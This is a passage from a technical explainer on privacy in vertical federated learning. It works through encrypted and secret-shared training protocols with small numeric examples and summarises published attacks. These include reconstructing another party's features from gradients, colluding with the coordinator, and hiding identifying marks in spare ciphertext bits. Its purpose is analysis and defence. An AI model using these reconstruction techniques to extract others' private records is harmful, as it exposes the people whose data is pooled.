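The best argument for formal guarantees is that defenses without them have failed. Decoy features stopped the attack they were built for, but an attacker who expected them got around them. The cancelling noise passed its own attack test, even though two messages are enough to remove it. A valid differential privacy proof holds even against attacks nobody has thought of and outside facts that Alice acquires years later. It also lets Bob calculate how much of his protection each new project uses up.

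But the proof has to hold for the whole protocol, and in the examples above it often doesn't. Some proofs cover one message but not the full run, and others cover a person's own value but not its effect on the model. Before relying on a stated $\varepsilon$, Bob should check which unit it protects, how many rounds it covers, and whether any message depends on data without added noise.

The loss of accuracy is hardest to avoid at prediction time. In training, Alice can average the noise over thousands of patients. If Bob's fitted values have noise of 8.9, the error in an average over 10,000 patients is 0.089. But to make a prediction for a new patient, she needs that patient's own value. Suppose two blood test results are equally common and call for different treatment. With $\varepsilon = 1$ for Bob's block, Alice can tell from his answer which result a patient has at most 73% of the time,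 whatever type of noise he uses. If she could do better, his answer would reveal more than the guarantee allows. Better mathematics can't remove this conflict, because the information that makes the prediction useful is the same information that the guarantee limits.

Strong privacy guarantees are realistic when Alice wants a population-level result, such as the coefficients of a model for 100,000 patients, and Bob can release noisy sums or a noisy table once. They are also realistic for common yes/no labels that Alice randomly flips once before training. For person-by-person predictions, a small $\varepsilon$ makes Bob's help nearly useless, and an $\varepsilon$ in the hundreds gives no meaningful guarantee. Moderate noise may still be worthwhile for these predictions because it prevents exact equation solving and makes rare values harder to spot, but Bob should judge it by how inaccurate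 it makes the estimates of an attacker who knows about the noise.

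## Encrypted and secret-shared training, and what still leaks

Noise protects a number by making it less accurate, whereas cryptography can hide it and keep it exact. With cryptography, who the number is hidden from depends on which values each party can decrypt.

Encrypting the connection between Alice and Bob prevents an eavesdropper from learning anything from the residuals they exchange, but Bob still decrypts each residual he receives and can run every attack described so far. To hide intermediate values from each other too, they have to compute with numbers that neither can read. *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning* (Jin, Rachuri and colleagues, 2026) calls this *input privacy* and distinguishes it from *output privacy*, which limits what people can infer from the finished model. A protocol can provide perfect input privacy without providing any output privacy.

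### Logistic regression on encrypted numbers

*Homomorphic encryption* allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. Many vertical systems use a scheme called Paillier, in which anyone can add two encrypted numbers or multiply an encrypted number by a known one:

$$\mathrm{Enc}(u)\oplus\mathrm{Enc}(v)=\mathrm{Enc}(u+v), \qquad c\otimes\mathrm{Enc}(u)=\mathrm{Enc}(cu).$$

Only the holder of the private key can decrypt the result. In FATE, a widely used open-source framework from WeBank, a third party called the coordinator or arbiter holds the key for logistic regression.

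Suppose a batch has two patients with labels $1$ and $-1$. Alice holds the features $(1,2)$ for the first patient and $(3,1)$ for the second, and her coefficients are 0.2 and 0.1, so her scores are 0.4 and 0.7. Bob holds one feature, which is 2 for the first patient and $-1$ for the second, and his coefficient is 0.3. As before, a straight line replaces the logistic curve, so each patient's weight in the gradient is $(F_i-2y_i)/4$.

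1. Bob encrypts his scores, 0.6 and $-0.3$, and sends them to Alice.
2. Without decrypting them, Alice adds her own scores, subtracts twice the labels, and divides by four. She now has the encrypted weights, $-0.25$ and 0.6, but can't read them. She sends them to Bob.
3. Each side multiplies the encrypted weights by its own features and adds up. Alice gets her encrypted gradient, $(1.55, 0.1)$, and Bob gets his, $-1.1$.
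4. Each side adds a random mask to its encrypted gradient. Alice adds 5 and $-3$, Bob adds 4, and both send the results to the coordinator. (Real masks come from a far larger range, since small ones would reveal the rough size of the gradient.)
5. The coordinator decrypts $(6.55, -2.9)$ and 2.9 and returns them. Alice and Bob subtract their masks.

| Party | What it can read at the end |
|---|---|
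| Alice | Her own gradient, $(1.55, 0.1)$ |
| Bob | His own gradient, $-1.1$ |
| Coordinator, with masks | Random-looking numbers |
| Coordinator, without masks | Both gradients |

Alice can work out the weights and Bob's scores from her gradient, even though nobody has decrypted them. She has two features and there are two patients, so she can solve for the weights and then for the scores, as in the earlier section on gradients. The scores are 0.6 and $-0.3$, the numbers Bob encrypted in step 1.

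Li, Bao and colleagues (2021), in *Privacy Threats Analysis to Secure Federated Learning*, carried out this attack on FATE with an honest coordinator. They derived equations for Bob's person-by-person Gram matrix from how his scores change between training steps, then calculated how many of his values Alice must already know to find the rest. If Bob has $p$ features, she needs $p(p-1)/2$ suitably placed values, or $(p-1)(p-2)/2$ if she also knows his coefficients. With ten features, that is 45 or 36 values.

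| Data set | Bob's features | People in the batch | Share of Bob's values known beforehand | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor temperature | 2 | 9 | 0% | 0.015 seconds |
| Red wine | 5 | 9 | 13% | 0.3 seconds |
| Residential buildings | 35 | 67 | 24% | 10 minutes |
| Residential buildings | 52 | 55 | 45% | 42 minutes |

The reconstructed values in these four tests had average errors below 0.05%. However, the attack is harder than it looks from the calculation. Li and colleagues get the Gram matrix from two successive iterations, but Alice needs about as many steps as Bob has features, as shown in the earlier section on gradient steps. In their attack, she also finds Bob's coefficients by requesting predictions for made-up feature values. In a real vertical system, Bob looks up his features himself, so she would usually need the larger number of known values.

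### When the coordinator helps an attacker

In *Practical Privacy Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2020) attack the same kind of protocol, but assume that Alice colludes with the coordinator. They argue that this is realistic because one of the participants usually runs the coordinator. Under this assumption, Alice doesn't need as many features as there are people in the batch.

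The protocol they attack has no masks, so the coordinator sees Bob's gradients and can also use its key to decrypt the scores he sent to Alice. Suppose the learning rate in the example is 0.1. Bob's gradient of $-1.1$ raises his coefficient by 0.11, and his scores move from 0.6 and $-0.3$ to 0.82 and $-0.41$. Alice divides the changes, 0.22 and $-0.11$, by 0.11 and gets his feature values, 2 and $-1$, with the correct signs. If Bob has several features, she needs as many independent equations as features.

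Weng and colleagues checked whether training in FATE produces enough independent equations for Alice to solve for all of Bob's training data. After 100 passes with batches smaller than 500, it did for a data set of 30,000 credit customers, where Bob had ten features, and for one of 946 vehicle silhouettes, where he had nine. The attack failed on breast cancer records, where Bob had 20 features. Weng and colleagues suspect that this data set has too many features for its few records. Another possible reason is that some features nearly duplicate each other, so Bob's updates don't point in enough different directions.

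Masks would have weakened this attack. The coordinator could still decrypt Bob's scores but not his gradients, so Alice would learn his features only up to a rotation. Masks don't protect Alice's labels, though. If Bob colludes with the coordinator, he can decrypt the weights from step 2, and their signs usually reveal her labels.

### Hiding extra information in encrypted numbers

SecureBoost, a protocol for boosted trees, has no coordinator. Alice holds the key and sends Bob an encrypted gradient for every person. Bob sorts the people into bins by feature value, adds up the encrypted gradients in each bin, and returns the sums. Alice decrypts the sums and uses them to choose a cut-off.

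The encryption works on 1,024-bit numbers, but a gradient takes up only 64 bits, and the other 960 are normally zeros. Weng and colleagues have Alice fill those bits with marks that identify people. Suppose she marks three patients 001, 010 and 100. If the sum for a bin ends in 101, the bin contains the first and third patients. Bob can't see the marks, and they are too small to affect the training.

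With the most reliable settings, Alice placed 1,860 credit customers in the correct bin for each of Bob's ten features. If she marked different people in each tree, 13 trees would cover all 24,000 training records. She would then know everyone's bin for each feature and the order of the bins, but not the values that separate them. For a feature with 33 bins, 320 complete records were enough to find all of those values.

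Weng and colleagues call this attacker semi-honest, but by the definition used here Alice is malicious, because she alters the numbers she sends. They also report that a classifier trained on the leaked bins was 81.23% accurate, the same as one trained on the real data. This is weak evidence that the leaked data are valuable, because they say five sixths of the customers belong to one class, so always guessing that class would be right about 83% of the time. Bob could probably scramble the marks by adding random digits of his own to the spare part of each sum, but Weng and colleagues don't test this defence.

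Hu and colleagues show that a malicious party can also get around the batch-size limit in encrypted logistic regression, by generating extra encrypted values and compressing them. The example shows how compression can help. Alice can't read the encrypted weights, $-0.25$ and 0.6, but she can add 1 to each and multiply by 100, which gives 75 and 160. She then combines them:

$$75 + 1000\times160 = 160{,}075 .$$

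If she submits this in place of one entry of her gradient, the decrypted number contains both weights. The coordinator sees only a masked number, so it can't detect the substitution. A 1,024-bit number has about 300 digits, so one entry could carry dozens of weights.

Even if nobody decrypts a value, it stays secret only if it can't be worked out from the numbers that someone does decrypt. In the attack by Li and colleagues, Alice calculated Bob's scores exactly, although nobody had decrypted them.

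### Decrypting only the result

Alice and Bob can reveal much less if they keep every number hidden until the model is finished. One way is *secret sharing*, which splits a number into random-looking parts that add up to it. To add shared numbers, each side just adds its own parts, but multiplying them takes more work. Suppose Alice has 3, Bob has 5, and they want shares of the product.

1. A helper gives Alice the random number 10 and Bob the random number 7. It also splits the product of these, 70, into 100 for Alice and $-30$ for Bob.
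2. Alice sends Bob $3-10=-7$, and Bob sends Alice $5-7=-2$.
3. Alice calculates $100+3\times(-2)=94$. Bob calculates $-30+(-7)\times7=-79$.

The shares 94 and $-79$ add up to 15, but neither side has learned the other's number.

The coefficients of a linear regression are $(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y$, so the two parties need only the inner products between columns to compute them. Gascón and colleagues (2017) built a protocol on this fact. As *VAFL* describes it, the parties first compute shares of the inner products, then use a *garbled circuit* to solve for the coefficients. A garbled circuit is an encrypted version of a calculation that one party prepares and another runs without seeing any intermediate value. The protocol fitted a model to a million records with 100 features in less than an hour. The number of records affects only the inner-product step, so with 100 features the garbled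 circuit always solves 100 equations in 100 unknowns.

The protocol by Gascón and colleagues came after a 2011 protocol by Hall and colleagues. *Differentially Private Linear Regression with Linked Data* (2023) lists both among regression methods that prevent disclosure between organisations. Such methods still have higher overhead than ordinary regression. *EVA-S3PC* (2024), which proposes a protocol for secure matrix multiplication, criticises the approach of Gascón and colleagues for its high overhead and limited precision in non-linear calculations.

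### What a shared covariance matrix reveals

Earlier proposals by statisticians, including Karr and colleagues, hide the records but let all parties see the inner products, or equivalently the covariance matrix. Everyone can then compute the regression without a garbled circuit. But in vertical data, Alice can also use the matrix to predict each of Bob's features from her own. If $b$ is one of his columns, the matrix contains $X_a^\top b$, and her best predictions are

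$$X_a(X_a^\top X_a)^{-1}X_a^\top b = H_a b .$$

In the first four-patient example, Alice's feature is $a=(1,1,-1,-1)$ and Bob's blood test is $b=(2,0,0,-2)$. The inner products are $a^\top a=4$, $a^\top b=4$ and $b^\top b=8$. Alice's coefficient is 1, so her predictions are $(1,1,-1,-1)$. The squares of her predictions add up to 4, which is half of $b^\top b$, so she knows that her predictions account for half of the variation in Bob's blood test.

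She can do better by also using the lengths of stay, $y=(3,1,-1,-3)$, as a predictor. The matrix has to include the labels for the regression to be computed, so it also includes $y^\top b=12$. Her best prediction is then $y-a=(2,0,0,-2)$, which is Bob's column. She can tell that it is exact because its squares add up to 8, which equals $b^\top b$.

Real data seldom fit this well, so an honest Alice would usually get only estimates. A malicious Alice can get exact values by adding a column to her table with a 1 for one patient and a 0 for everyone else. The inner products of this column with Bob's columns are Bob's complete record for that patient. The protocol of Gascón and colleagues keeps these inner products in secret shares, so she never sees them.

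### Two designs from 2026

Neural networks are much harder to train in secret than linear regression, because every step requires many multiplications. In April 2026, Jin and colleagues published a system that does only part of the work in secret and adds noise to protect the output:

1. Each organisation runs its data through its own network, which it has trained beforehand, and splits the outputs into secret shares for three servers. The label holder does the same with the labels.
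2. The servers train a final layer on the shares. They limit each person's influence on the gradient, add up the gradients over a batch, and add noise to the sum, all without seeing the values.
3. They reveal only the finished layer.

This design needs less noise than one in which Bob protects each person's output himself, because the servers add noise to a sum over 128 people. In tests on small photographs (CIFAR-10) split between two organisations, the model was right 64% of the time after 100 passes with $\varepsilon=1$. When each organisation added noise to its own outputs instead, accuracy was 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. Training for only 20 passes gave 69%, compared with 90% for a model without protection.

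The secrecy requires a lot of time and network traffic. On a laptop with a simulated local network, one batch took 15 seconds and 474 megabytes of traffic. The published timings imply about 313 batches per pass, so 20 passes would take roughly 26 hours and send 3 terabytes. In another version, the organisations also update their own networks. Each batch then takes 133 seconds and 6.2 gigabytes, so the full training would take nearly ten days and send 39 terabytes. This raised accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points on these photographs, which hardly seems worth the extra time and traffic.

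The system is secure as long as everyone follows the protocol and no two of the three servers pool the data they hold. The privacy guarantee covers training, but to use the finished layer on a new patient, someone still has to combine Bob's output for that patient with Alice's.

*VAFL*, from November 2026, avoids iterative training by solving a ridge regression directly. An agent holds the decryption key and multiplies or inverts masked matrices for the parties. The heavy computation depends mainly on the number of features. With four times as many records, training took only 1.03 times as long on two sets of photographs and 1.77 times as long on flight-control data. Going from 2 to 16 parties raised the training time on the flight-control data from 1.3 to 6.2 seconds, but those runs used no encryption.

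It does not try to keep labels or outputs secret, and it protects features only in their original coordinates. This standard is weak if Alice colludes with the agent. To compute inner products, the parties use a matrix version of the multiplication above, with the agent as the helper. The agent therefore knows the random numbers that Bob subtracted from his table, and Alice can add them back to his message to get a rotated copy of the table. Bob's features still count as protected by *VAFL*'s standard, but several of the attacks that use known records start from such a copy.

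| Design | What the protocol reveals | What breaks its secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted logistic regression (Li and colleagues) | To each party, its own gradient after every batch | Small batches, or either party colluding with the coordinator |
| SecureBoost (Weng and colleagues) | To Alice, a sum of gradients for every bin | Marks that Alice hides in the gradients |
| Training on three servers (Jin and colleagues) | The finished layer, with noise; noisy gradients too if the organisations update their networks | Any two servers colluding |
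| Closed-form solution (*VAFL*) | To each party, its own coefficients | Any party colluding with the agent |

### What the agreed output reveals

Suppose Alice and Bob run a perfect protocol on the four patients, and it reveals only the final coefficients, 1 for her feature and 1 for his. Alice subtracts her own part of the model from the lengths of stay:

$$(3,1,-1,-3)-(1,1,-1,-1)=(2,0,0,-2).$$

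She now has all of Bob's blood test results, although the cryptography worked exactly as intended.

In general, subtracting her part from the labels gives her Bob's contribution plus the joint model's residual:

$$y-X_a\beta_a = X_b\beta_b + r .$$

If Bob's contribution accounts for 20% of the variance in the labels and the joint model leaves 50% unexplained, the correlation between Alice's estimate of Bob's contribution and its true value is $\sqrt{0.2/0.7}=0.53$. The better the joint model fits, the more she learns. She uses only her own coefficients and labels, so hiding Bob's coefficients from her doesn't reduce what she learns.

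The parties could keep all the coefficients in secret shares and reveal only predictions for new patients. But then the earlier section's attacks on predictions apply, and better encryption can't prevent them, because Alice is supposed to receive the predictions.
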